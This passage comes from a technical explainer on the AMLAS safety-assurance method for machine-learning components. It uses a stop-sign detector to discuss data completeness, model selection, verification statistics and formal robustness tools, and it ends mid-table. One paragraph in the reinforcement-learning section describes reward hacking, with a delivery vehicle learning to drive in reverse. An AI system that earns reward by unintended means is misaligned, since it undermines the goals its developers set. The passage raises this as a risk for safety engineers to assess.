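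Merging the wildlife signs is probably harmless for a detector meant to find stop signs, but the merged class doesn't meet DR4 as written, because the individual signs still appear in unequal numbers. If the car needed to respond differently to deer and to wild horses, merging them would remove information it needs, and the engineers would have to go back to Stage 2. DR4 also doesn't mention images without signs, which the team needs to measure false detections under SR2.

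Synthetic rain could be a good way to meet DR5, but only with evidence that it resembles real rain. Besides adding streaks to an image, real rain leaves drops on the windscreen, throws up spray and makes the road reflective. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to identify such gaps between simulation and reality and show that they do not matter. The team could save its few real images of heavy rain for testing and check whether a detector trained on synthetic rain works on them. It would also need to count the images for each combination of conditions, because a dataset with enough rainy images overall may still have none of a damaged sign in heavy rain at night.

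### Why completeness runs out

Version 1 has an example of a system that recognises 43 classes of road sign. Its data should vary in time of day (seven values), weather (seven) and how much of the sign is hidden (eight). That makes

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations.

A systematic check might find, for instance, that the data contain no 40 mph sign that is half hidden, in light rain, early in the morning. The feature table for the stop-sign detector covers a single class of sign but has six features:

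4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

Every new feature multiplies the total. If the team added three levels of dirt on the camera lens, there would be 5,184 combinations.

Some combinations of conditions hardly ever occur. Suppose that 1% of signs are in heavy fog when the car passes, 1% have severe damage and 2% are half hidden. If these conditions are independent, all three apply to one sign in 500,000. A car that passes 100 stop signs every 1,000 miles would have to drive about five million miles to see one example.

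One example of each combination would also not be enough to measure performance. To show with 95% confidence that the detector finds at least 95% of the signs in a given combination, testers need 59 different signs and no misses. Testing all 1,728 combinations this way would take more than 100,000 signs.

These totals also depend on quantisation, which means dividing a continuous quantity into a limited number of levels. A sign can be hidden by any amount, but the stop-sign table has only three levels (none, 10% and 50%), so it does not include a sign that is 30% hidden. Using the eight levels from version 1 would increase the number of combinations to 4,608.

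Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to justify the levels they choose. One reasonable way is to vary one feature in small steps and see where the detector's performance changes. If performance is steady until 40% of the object is hidden and then drops sharply, the levels need to be close together around 40%, and a gap between 10% and 50% is too wide.

A full table covers only the features someone thought to include. Version 1 treats weather as one feature, which can be rain or fog but not both, so developers could fill all 16,856 combinations without a picture of rain and fog together. The stop-sign table lists rain and fog separately but leaves out snow.

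### Justifying the gaps

Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot achieve completeness. They ask engineers to identify the incomplete areas, explain why the gaps are not a problem for assuring the system, and include the explanation in the validation results [S].

DR5 already excludes combinations that are not viable, although Paterson and colleagues do not define "viable". Engineers might leave out sun glare at night, but should be careful if "glare" includes oncoming headlights. If a combination can occur, they could show that the rest of the system deals with it, perhaps because the car does not drive in heavy fog.

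Rarity is a weaker reason. A thousand missing combinations that each apply to one sign in 100,000 together apply to one sign in 100.

Engineers may also want to argue that the detector will work because it works in similar conditions. Pairwise coverage, a common compromise in ordinary software testing, requires every pair of values to occur together at least once. In a small example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), nine of the 34 test cases are enough. The stop-sign table has 183 pairs of values, and around 20 well-chosen combinations would cover them all.

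This works if failures come from one or two conditions at a time. But Paterson and colleagues single out a partly hidden sign in fog and low light as a difficult combination, and it involves three conditions. A data set could contain every pair of these conditions without containing all three together.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) examines whether classifiers' accuracy under simple combinations of distortions can predict their accuracy under more complicated ones. The distortions were changes to images and text, such as blurring a picture or changing its brightness. If two distortions acted independently, a classifier that was right 90% of the time under one and 80% under the other would be right 72% of the time under both. Distortions often interact, so the team trained a second model on results for one and two distortions and used it to predict the results for three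 and four. The error was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer classifier runs than full testing.

This could help the stop-sign team decide which missing combinations to collect first, but it would not justify leaving them empty. SR1 allows the detector to miss a sign in only 5% of frames, so an error of several percentage points could hide a failure. The figure is also an aggregate over many combinations, and a safety case has to address the worst ones. The method needs a trained model, so the team can use it only after going through Stage 4 at least once.

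A model will not necessarily handle new combinations of familiar conditions. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that predictions for such combinations can succeed under particular structural conditions and fail without them. An engineer who relies on neighbouring combinations therefore needs evidence that the detector behaves predictably between them.

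### The data argument

In Activity 9, engineers fill in the third argument pattern:

| Claim | What it states | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| G3.1 | The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient | G3.2 and G3.3 |
| G3.2 | The data requirements are sufficient to make a satisfactory model possible | Justification report [M] |
| G3.3 | The data satisfy the data requirements | G3.4 to G3.7, read with the data generation log [Q] |
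| G3.4 | The data meet the relevance requirements | Validation results [S] |
| G3.5 | The data meet the completeness requirements | Validation results [S] |
| G3.6 | The data meet the accuracy requirements | Validation results [S] |
| G3.7 | The data meet the balance requirements | Validation results [S] |

The pattern applies to all three data sets, but Paterson and colleagues say elsewhere that verification data need not be balanced or complete, because they should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases. A good verification set could therefore fail DR4 and DR5, and consequently G3.5 and G3.7. The simplest solution is to write separate requirements for the verification data, but the worked example has only one set.

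G3.2 is limited to the claim that the data make it possible to create a model that meets the ML safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee such a model. Infinitely many functions give the right answers for the training examples but differ on other inputs. The function the developers get depends on the type of network, its settings, the training time and the random numbers used at the start. Good data also don't help if the network is too small to learn from them.

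Even this modest claim is difficult to support in Stage 3, because the best proof that a satisfactory model is possible would be the model itself, which nobody has trained yet. So the justification report has to rely on expert review and statistical analysis.

If training later fails, the fault could be in the data or in how the developers used it. To find out, they could train on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it. If the error is still falling when they reach the full dataset, more data will probably help. If it levelled off early, more of the same data probably won't help, and the developers should look at the model, the labels or the conditions missing from the data.

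## Stage 4: training, testing and selecting the model

In Stage 4 of AMLAS, developers train the detector. In Activity 10, they create candidate models from the development data [N]. In Activity 11, they run the candidates on the internal test data [O] and select one. In Activity 12, engineers complete the argument that the model and the way it was developed are good enough.

### Creating candidate models

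Developers first choose a type of model. Hawkins and colleagues suggest decision trees or random forests for predicting the course of a patient's illness. A decision tree is a series of questions about the input, such as whether the patient is over 60, and a random forest combines the predictions of many trees. Clinicians can see how these models reach a prediction if there are only a few inputs, although this is easier with one tree than with several hundred. Neural networks suit camera images better because they learn from the training images which patterns of pixels matter.

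For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a widely used neural network for finding objects in images, because other teams have used it successfully in autonomous driving. That is a sensible reason to try YOLO, but it does not show that YOLO can meet SR1. With the 60-degree lens from Stage 3, a sign 80 metres away is only about 16 pixels wide in the image. Developers often shrink images to 640 pixels wide before giving them to YOLO, and this would reduce the sign to about five pixels. Keeping the full resolution would avoid this but require more computing power in the car.

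To save time, Paterson and colleagues also consider transfer learning, in which training starts from the parameters of an existing network instead of random numbers. They would use a network built for an autonomous truck, reasoning that trucks and cars encounter similar scenes. But a truck's camera sits higher, and the network's parameters still reflect its developers' training images, which the Stage 3 checks did not cover. If some of those images are also in the internal test data or the verification data, the detector will score better than it should.

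Developers then create many candidates by varying the random starting numbers and the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers in the network.

The main danger is overfitting, where a model performs well on the development data and poorly on other data. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that learns to separate safe situations from hazardous ones using real and simulated images. The real images contain sensor noise and the simulated ones contain rendering flaws, and the model may fit these instead of the situations. Hazardous scenes are also more common among the simulated images, so the model could learn to treat a simulated look as a sign of danger. Similarly, a stop-sign detector could learn to treat synthetic rain as evidence of a stop sign if every image with synthetic rain contained one.

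One defence is cross-validation. Developers divide the development data into, say, five parts, train on four, measure the error on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing once. With video, they have to keep all the frames of one sign in the same part, as with the rotated copies of an X-ray in Stage 3.

Another defence against overfitting is early stopping, which ends training before the model starts to memorise examples. In a sample log entry from Hawkins and colleagues, training ends once the loss has stayed within a small range for ten iterations. This prevents overfitting only if developers measure the loss on examples kept out of training, because the training loss also levels off when a model has memorised its examples. Developers can also use regularisation, which adds a penalty for complexity to the loss so that training favours a simpler network.

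The developers record these decisions and their reasons in the model development log [U], along with the software tools they used and the effect of each choice on performance or robustness. A typical entry would give a confidence threshold and the number of false positives that led them to choose it. Paterson and colleagues require developers who combine training techniques in a new way to show that the techniques work together.

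### Choosing between candidates that pass

In Activity 11, developers check each candidate against the ML safety requirements and record the results [X]. Several candidates may pass. Paterson and colleagues suggest comparing them by how often they miss signs (SR1) and how often they report signs that are not there (SR2). This table uses invented figures:

| Detector | Signs missed per frame (limit 5%) | False signs per frame (limit 1%) | Result |
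|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 0.9% | Pareto optimal |
| B | 3.0% | 0.4% | Pareto optimal |
| C | 3.5% | 0.6% | Worse than B on both |
| D | 4.5% | 0.1% | Pareto optimal |
| E | 1.0% | 1.5% | Fails SR2 |

A passing candidate is Pareto optimal if no other passing candidate beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. Nobody should choose C, because B is better on both measures. The choice between A, B and D depends on how each kind of error affects the car. At 30 frames per second, A produces a false detection about every four seconds and D about every 33 seconds. The decision component has to ignore isolated false detections anyway, so A may be the best choice because it misses the fewest signs. If A's false detections tend to last for several frames, B or D may be safer.

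This comparison leaves out SR3 and MLR2, so the detector that does best in it could still be the worst of the three in fog. It also uses SR1 and SR2 directly instead of MLR1, which is another reason to write limits on these errors into the ML safety requirements.

The best choice of model can also depend on where the system operates. Hawkins and colleagues describe five models that all meet the minimum accuracy for ten classes of object, but each is better than the others at one particular class. A model chosen for a city may therefore not suit the countryside.

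### An example from eye medicine

Hawkins and colleagues use a medical model to show why developers may need more than one measure. The model sorts patients with possible retinal disease into urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral and observation. Sending an urgent case for observation is a worse mistake than sending a semi-urgent one.

To assess the urgent referrals, testers plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the hit rate (the share of urgent cases the model identifies) against the false alarm rate (the share of other cases it wrongly classifies as urgent). Each point on the curve corresponds to a different threshold, and a perfect model would reach the top left corner, with every urgent case found and no false alarms. Eight specialists judged the same cases, and each appears as a single point on the graph. The model outperforms any specialist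 whose point lies below its curve.

Testers use a confusion matrix to see what happened to the urgent cases that the model missed, which the curve does not show. The matrix is a table of how many cases of each true class the model put into each category. The model classified 13 urgent cases as routine, while one of the specialists did so 20 times. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the model is better than this specialist at avoiding that mistake, though a difference of seven cases could be chance. A reviewer would also want to compare how many urgent cases each sent for observation, since that mistake would be even more dangerous.

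### Why the best score is too good

Developers must not train on the internal test data, because the model's score on them would then overstate its performance. Choosing the candidate with the best score on those data has a milder form of the same effect. Suppose the data contain 1,000 stop signs and the pass mark is 95%. A detector that finds 94% of signs on average has about a one in ten chance of passing by luck. If the developers test 20 such detectors and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 88%. Real candidates share training data and tend to miss the same signs, so the true chance would be lower, but the best score out of many is still likely to overstate that candidate's performance.

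The hidden verification data correct for this because nobody used them to choose the model. On 1,000 new signs, the lucky detector would again have only a one in ten chance of passing.

This protection weakens if the developers can keep trying. If they respond to each failure by submitting another 94% detector, one will probably have passed by the seventh attempt. The verification team should therefore collect new data for later attempts, or at least report the number of attempts.

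### The learning argument

In Activity 12, engineers fill in the fourth argument pattern, which has no G4.4:

| Claim | What it states | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| G4.1 | The development of the model is sufficient | G4.2 and G4.3 |
| G4.2 | The selected model satisfies the ML safety requirements on the internal test data | Internal test results [X] |
| G4.3 | The development approach is sufficient | G4.5 to G4.7 |
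| G4.5 | The type of model is appropriate | Model development log [U] |
| G4.6 | The model's parameters are appropriate | Model development log [U] |
| G4.7 | The development process is appropriate | Model development log [U] |

In G4.6, "parameters" must mainly mean hyperparameters, since nobody could justify millions of learned numbers one by one. The pattern also lists constraints such as cost and computing resources. Paterson and colleagues accept that these will influence the design, but developers have to show that the constraints do not compromise the safety requirements.

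G4.3 concerns how the developers made the model. This matters when the model has passed its tests because even a large test covers a tiny fraction of the images the camera could produce. Someone has to argue that the model will behave on other images as it did on the test images, and the way it learned is relevant to that argument.

Process evidence is most useful when it affects how much weight the test results deserve. Suppose two detectors each find 96% of the signs in their tests. The first was one of three candidates, and its developers kept all the frames of each sign in either the training set or the test set. The second was the best of 400 candidates, and its developers split the frames at random between the two sets. The first score is much better evidence, but a reviewer could learn this only from the logs.

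The rest of the process evidence is weaker. Choosing a popular network and standard training makes some mistakes less likely, but no known method guarantees a safe neural network. Whether a choice is "appropriate" is also a matter of judgement, and the developers write the log themselves. A reviewer should probably give G4.5 and G4.6 less weight than the test results, and examine G4.7 mainly for anything that made the tests too easy.

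### When no candidate passes

If every candidate model fails, the developers have to look for patterns in the failures, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a model fails more often on images with bright sunlight, which suggests returning to Stage 3 to collect more of these images. The developers would also need some new internal test images, because they have studied the failures in the old ones.

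If more data do not help, the requirement may be unachievable, and the engineers have to return to Stage 2. They can lower the threshold to whatever the best candidate achieved only if they show that the car would still be safe, because Activity 4 applies to the new threshold too. If the car would not be safe, they need to change something else in the system, perhaps by adding a sensor.

Agile software teams are used to this kind of repetition, because they work in short cycles called sprints and revise their plans as they go. *Agile Management for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of published research, identified eight agile approaches to managing machine-learning projects. One fits a full cycle of CRISP-DM, a standard process for data-mining projects, into each sprint.

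AgileAMLAS (Victoria Hodge and Matt Osborne, August 2025) applies the idea to safety assurance. According to the University of York (2026), it combines the processes and documents of AMLAS with those of agile software development and machine-learning engineering, and covers the component's whole life. Its step-by-step guidelines draw on DevOps, which joins the development and operation of software, and MLOps, which does the same for trained models.

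Working this way should help safety engineers find problems like those with MLR1 before they become expensive, but every new version needs new evidence. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues point out in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that retraining creates a new model, so the existing safety case may no longer be valid. A team that released a detector every two weeks would have to verify 26 models a year, and reusing the same verification data would lead to the problem of repeated attempts.

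### Learning without a labelled data set

So far, every example has had a right answer. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns by acting and receiving a reward, a number that depends on what happens next. AI Clinician, the sepsis system, learned this way. There are no labels to check for accuracy, and it may take many steps to find out whether an action was good. There is also no fixed data set to check for completeness before training, because the program's actions determine which situations it encounters. If developers change the reward, the program explores differently and generates different data.

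*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* presents an adapted method called AMLAS-RL, which keeps the six stages but changes some of their inputs and outputs:

| Stage | What changes in AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | The requirements [H] overlap with those for the whole system and concern sequences of actions |
| 3 | A training plan [N], an internal test plan [O] and a verification plan [P] replace the three data sets |
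| 4 | Developers work from the first two plans and record the reward function in the log [U] |
| 5 | An independent team works from the verification plan |
| 6 | The log of erroneous behaviour [DD] has to cover sequences of states |

AMLAS-RL, a paper from York, demonstrates its method with a simulated delivery vehicle. The developers tested the trained vehicle on 1,000 missions with randomly placed objects. A verification team then ran 500 random missions and another 250 that started close to an obstacle.

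| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal before energy runs out | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests but missed two of its targets when it started near the obstacle, so the team recommends going back to Stage 3.

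The results are not conclusive. A vehicle with a true success rate of 60% could easily score 57.6% in 250 missions, and 60.2% in 1,000 missions is equally weak evidence that the true rate is above 60%. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the results are averages. Many missions could have had 30 or 40 steps even though the average was 16, so the vehicle may have failed this requirement from the start. The developers' collision rate must also contain an error, because 7.56% of 1,000 missions is 75.6 collisions.

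The reward function contains a more serious error. It is meant to reward the vehicle for approaching the goal and penalise it for entering an unsafe zone or hitting the obstacle. The paper gives the reward as R = r − c, where r is the reward for progress and c is −0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 in a collision. Subtracting a negative number increases the reward, so a collision would add 10 to it. The low collision rate suggests that the formula is a misprint and the program was correct. Still, the error is a good reason to put the reward function in the log, where a reviewer can check it.

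Even a correct reward function can lead to reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward in a way nobody wanted. For example, the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its cargo. The team also leaves open how to separate Stages 3 and 4. Developers write the reward function in Stage 4, but it affects which situations the vehicle explores and therefore the data that Stage 3 is supposed to assure.

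### Large language models

Large language models, which are outside Paterson and colleagues' primary concern, are trained to predict the next piece of a text, so each training example has a right answer. But matching those answers does not show whether a model is safe to use. If a hospital wants a model to summarise patient records, many different summaries would be acceptable, so there is no single label to compare each one with.

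The University of York lists no 2026 paper that extends AMLAS to language models. The closest York work is *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which responds partly to the growing use of AI, including language models, in safety-critical systems. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, the BIG Argument builds on AMLAS, SACE and York's ethics assurance method, and supports the safe deployment of the most advanced AI models. The BIG Argument covers whole systems, so engineers would still need evidence about the language model itself.

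Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose their own templates for claims, arguments and evidence in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, and illustrate them with a government system that evaluates tenders. They argue that traditional safety cases fit generative models poorly because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and often have no agreed right answers to test it against. A supplier may also change the model without telling the company that uses it.

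That company would struggle to complete the Stage 4 argument. It could test the model and offer the results as evidence for G4.2, at least until the supplier changed something, but it would need the supplier's development log to support G4.5 to G4.7.

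## Stage 5: verifying the model independently

In Stage 5, a verification team tests the detector on images that its developers have never seen. In Activity 13, the team checks the selected model [V] against the ML safety requirements [H], using the verification data [P]. It reports the results [Z] and keeps a record [AA] of what it did and why. In Activity 14, engineers complete the fifth argument pattern.

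Hawkins and colleagues require at least one verification activity for every ML safety requirement. The activity can be a test, which runs the model on examples, or formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a given range. AMLAS does not say how much evidence each activity should produce.

### Independence from the developers

The more harm a model could do, the more independent its verification should be. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using data from different hospitals as one form of independence. For a more critical model, different engineers or even a different organisation may need to do the testing. The guidance doesn't define levels of independence, so the stop-sign team would have to choose a level and justify it.

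The record [AA] must describe how the team kept its verification data from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass. In version 1, this record is a log that also explains the choice of tests and any translation of requirements into formal language. The 2025 version renames it the verification data justification, but the other explanations are still worth keeping because a reviewer will need them.

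Separate teams can still make the same mistake. If both teams use the same simulator to add rain to their images, the detector may learn to handle the simulator's rain and pass verification, then fail in real rain. Independence also does not correct a poor requirement such as MLR1.

### Testing to find failures

Hawkins and colleagues describe a neural network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and precipitation. Testers try evenly spaced values of each, and the network is safe at all but three points. They need more data around those points to find out how far each unsafe region extends. An unsafe region smaller than the spacing could also lie between two points that passed.

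For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues add images at the extremes of each range in MLR2 and combinations that have troubled human drivers or earlier autonomous vehicles. If no real photographs of a combination exist, the team alters other photographs.

Version 1 mentions several other sources of evidence. DeepRoad uses neural networks to generate varied driving scenes. DeepXplore and DeepTest record which of a network's neurons respond to each image, which helps testers find unusual cases. Hawkins and colleagues caution that this is not strictly the same as measuring how much of a program the tests have run. People have to judge some properties. For example, if a model maps the tissue in a retinal scan before making a diagnosis, testers can show clinicians the map without the diagnosis and check whether they can interpret it.

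Version 1 of AMLAS requires the results to cover the dimensions of variability and their relevant combinations, whereas the 2025 version allows verification data to be incomplete. The later position is more practical, given the 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign table, but the team must then decide which gaps are acceptable.

### How many frames are enough

AMLAS gives no sample sizes or confidence levels. The calculations below, which are not part of the method, show what a team would need to support SR2, which requires false detections to stay below 1% per frame.

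If the true rate of false detections is exactly 1%, the chance of seeing none in n independent frames is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n = 299. A team that sees none in 299 frames can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If it sees one, it needs 473 frames in total to reach the same conclusion.

This test can also fail good detectors. One with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 frames without a false detection only 22% of the time. To give such a detector a fair chance of passing, a team should plan a larger test that allows some errors.

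The bigger problem is that consecutive video frames are not independent. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 299 frames in just under ten seconds. The team would learn almost nothing from ten seconds of empty road about how the detector responds to red advertisements. A single advertisement could also cause a false detection in every frame where it appears.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If a test contains k scenes of m frames each, and the correlation between results in the same scene is ρ, then

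effective number of frames = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If a test set has 100 scenes of 120 frames each, and frames within a scene have a correlation of 0.9, the 12,000 frames provide about as much information as 111 independent ones. Filming more scenes would add much more information than filming each scene for longer.

Testing for rarer failures takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that the detector completely misses fewer than one stop sign in 1,000, testers need to run it on 2,995 different signs without a complete miss. At 100 signs per 1,000 miles, finding that many takes about 30,000 miles of driving.

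### Why a hard test does not give a failure rate

SR1 and SR2 concern the frames that the car will meet in operation. A verification set full of difficult images has a different mix, so its average result can be misleading. This table uses invented figures for two detectors, one weak in fog and the other weak in low sun:

| Condition | Share of road frames with a sign | Share of verification images | Missed by the detector weak in fog | Missed by the detector weak in low sun |
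|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 88% | 45% | 1% | 1% |
| Fog | 2% | 50% | 30% | 4% |
| Low sun | 10% | 5% | 2% | 45% |
| **Average on the road** | | | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| **Average in the verification set** | | | 15.6% | 4.7% |

SR1 allows the detector to miss 5% of frames. Because the testers concentrated on fog, the detector that is weak in fog fails on the verification set, though it would meet the limit on the road. The one that is weak in low sun passes but would exceed the limit on the road, so even a difficult test can be too lenient.

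The mix also affects false detections. Fog hides advertisements as well as signs, so a set that makes signs hard to find may make false detections less likely.

The hard images are still valuable. The detector that is weak in fog meets SR1 on average but misses 30% of foggy frames, and a random sample of driving might contain too little fog to reveal this. The team needs a hard set to find weaknesses and a representative sample of driving to estimate rates. In place of the representative sample, it could weight the results for each condition by how common that condition is on the road. This works only if the images are typical of the condition, because a 30% miss rate in the worst fog testers could find is not the miss rate in ordinary fog.

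### Local robustness

Formal verification can cover more images than any test. The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the model's output. For a classifier h, an image x and a distance ε, it requires

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.06, each value can rise or fall by up to 0.06, in any combination. A colour image of only 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so nobody could test all the combinations.

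Verification tools instead calculate limits on the network's output, layer by layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the results. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A tool that tracks only the range of each number does not account for the cancellation and gives −4 to 4.

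The wider range is safe to rely on, because it contains every possible output. But the tool cannot prove that the output stays below 3, even though it always does. More precise tools keep track of how the numbers depend on each other. If that is not enough, they split the problem into smaller cases and try again. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

A proof of local robustness covers only small changes to one image, and another photograph of the same sign may differ from it by much more. Local robustness also doesn't require the model's original answer to be correct. A detector that misses a faded sign could be perfectly robust if it also misses the sign in every slightly altered copy.

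### From pixel values to fog

A pixel-level guarantee is also hard to relate to the weather. Hawkins and colleagues point out that we can infer little about how a network copes with rain from knowing that it tolerates changes below 0.06 in each pixel.

DeepCert, a tool from York, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, measures robustness in terms of haze, blur and contrast instead. As Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, define it, haze of level ε and colour C changes each pixel x to

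x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single flat colour. With white haze (C = 1) at ε = 0.5, a dark pixel with value 0.2 becomes 0.6. For blur, ε sets how widely the tool averages each pixel with its neighbours.

DeepCert searches for the level at which a classifier first gets an image wrong. It tries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and keeps halving the interval. In testing mode, this can miss failures, because if the classifier is right at 0.5, the search never checks whether it is wrong at 0.3. The formal mode covers every level up to ε, but works only for certain kinds of network.

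The team tested DeepCert on six classifiers of German speed-limit signs. The classifier that was most accurate on clear images, at 98.8%, was less accurate than another at haze levels above about 0.7. Accuracy on one class of sign hardly changed with haze, but only because two of the classifiers assigned a completely blank image to that class.

In the formal results for the two smallest networks, the pixel-level measure was a poor predictor of how much haze a network could tolerate. For one image, both networks had a pixel-level limit of 0.002, but one tolerated haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. For another image, the network with the lower pixel-level limit tolerated more haze. The formal and testing modes agreed on all 30 images that the team checked, though this is a small sample from one class of sign.

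Paterson and colleagues propose using DeepCert to show that the stop-sign detector is at least as good in fog as a highly competent human driver. Their graph shows mean average precision falling as fog increases, until the detector violates MLR1 at fog levels above 0.5. The graph is illustrative and does not come from tests of a real detector. If normal operation never involves fog above 0.5, they say, the team may argue that the detector meets its robustness requirements.

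That argument needs a link between ε and real fog. In uniform fog, the share of light that gets through falls exponentially with distance, and meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% remains. If DeepCert's ε is the share of a sign's light that is lost, an ε of 0.5 for a sign 80 metres away corresponds to visibility of about 350 metres. With visibility of 100 metres, ε would be about 0.91. A detector that fails when ε is above 0.5 would therefore be unreliable at 80 metres in fog that many people drive in.

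By the same calculation, a pixel-level guarantee of 0.06 covers white haze only up to a level of 0.06. Visibility at that level is nearly four kilometres, which most drivers would not call fog.

DeepCert also applies the same haze to the whole image. This is reasonable for a close-up of one sign, but in a street scene distant objects are foggier than near ones. With visibility of 100 metres, a sign 20 metres away would have a haze level of about 0.45, half that of the sign at 80 metres. The team would need a fog model that accounts for distance. It would also need human drivers' results to compare with the detector's, because the graph has none.

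### How far formal tools scale in 2026

In 2025, Paterson and colleagues wrote that formal methods did not scale to the size of network used in many industrial applications. That claim is now too broad, given the results of an annual competition in which verification tools try to prove properties of neural networks or find counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

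| Task | Proved by the winning tool | Counterexamples found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with simplified (binary) arithmetic | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers trained to be robust, difficult cases | 27 | 11 | 22 |

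The ACAS Xu results are the easiest to use in a safety case. These networks have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so a proof about a range of inputs has a clear physical meaning. Early attempts at such proofs took up to several days, and some never finished. The time limit in 2026 was just under two minutes.

Proofs are now possible even for networks with as many parameters as VGG16, though some of its 18 verification tasks allowed only a single pixel to change.

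The YOLO result is closest to the stop-sign example, but the organisers used a much smaller network than the original and images of 52 × 52 pixels. If engineers shrank the car's 1,920-pixel-wide image to that size, a stop sign 80 metres away would be less than half a pixel wide. The property required that at least one box still find the same object. A detector could satisfy that property and also report signs that do not exist, so the proof would not support SR2.

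The traffic-sign networks show why accuracy alone is not enough evidence. One of them classified 96% of ordinary German test images correctly, yet the winning tool proved none of the robustness properties for any of the three networks. On a task from Collins Aerospace with 1.2 million input values, tools found counterexamples in all six cases. At this scale, formal tools may be more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out.

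Memory is one obstacle to verification. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its parameters alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory by 34–39% on some networks by splitting the parameters between two graphics processors, without changing the results.

The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner was among them, with one such error. The runner-up, built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check. Until then, a team could run two unrelated tools and compare their answers.

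For the stop-sign detector, formal verification could supplement testing by showing that small disturbances do not stop it detecting particular signs. No result in the competition comes close to proving MLR2 for a full-size detector across rain, fog, glare and damage.

### The verification argument

In Activity 14, engineers fill in the fifth argument pattern once for each ML safety requirement. They can use testing, formal verification or both, and must justify the choice.

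| Claim | What it states | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| G5.1 | The model satisfies the ML safety requirement | G5.2, with G5.3, G5.4 or both |
| G5.2 | Verification was independent of development | Verification record [AA] |
| G5.3 | The model satisfies the requirement on the test data | G5.5, G5.6 and G5.9 |
| G5.4 | Formal verification shows that the specified properties hold | G5.7 and G5.8 |
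| G5.5 | The test results show that the model meets the requirement | Test results [Z] |
| G5.6 | The test platform is sufficiently like the operational one | Left to the user |
| G5.7 | The formal results prove the properties for the model | Formal results [Z] |
| G5.8 | The formal model sufficiently represents the real model and its environment | Left to the user |
| G5.9 | The test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context | Verification record [AA] |

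G5.6 matters because testers often run a model on powerful office computers, while the car has a smaller one that may do the arithmetic differently. Similarly, G5.8 matters for proofs because most assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. An image very close to the boundary between two labels can therefore get different answers on different machines. For a proof about fog, G5.8 also depends on whether the haze formula resembles real fog. Hawkins and colleagues say they do not develop either claim further.

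The 2025 version adds G5.9, a separate claim that the test data are sufficient. In version 1, engineers had to justify the data in the log, but they could complete the pattern without making this claim. G5.9 doesn't specify how many images are enough, so the team has to set its own confidence level and sample size, preferably before it sees any results.

The word "intent" in G5.9 could affect what data the team needs. Separate photographs would be enough to calculate the score in MLR1, but the team also needs video of complete approaches to many different signs to check that the car would stop.

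## Stage 6: deployment and monitoring in operation

By the end of Stage 5, the stop-sign detector has passed its tests, probably on an office computer. It now has to work on a smaller computer in a car, on roads that change over time. Stage 6 covers installing the detector in the car and its operation afterwards.

The 2025 version of AMLAS rewrites this stage and reuses the letter labels for different documents. For example, [DD] is a list of mistakes the model may make in version 1 and a list of assumptions in the 2025 version.

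### The two versions side by side

| Activity | Version 1 | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Integrate the model into the system and predict its mistakes in the erroneous behaviour log [DD] | Record assumptions about the platform and environment in the deployment assumptions log [DD] |
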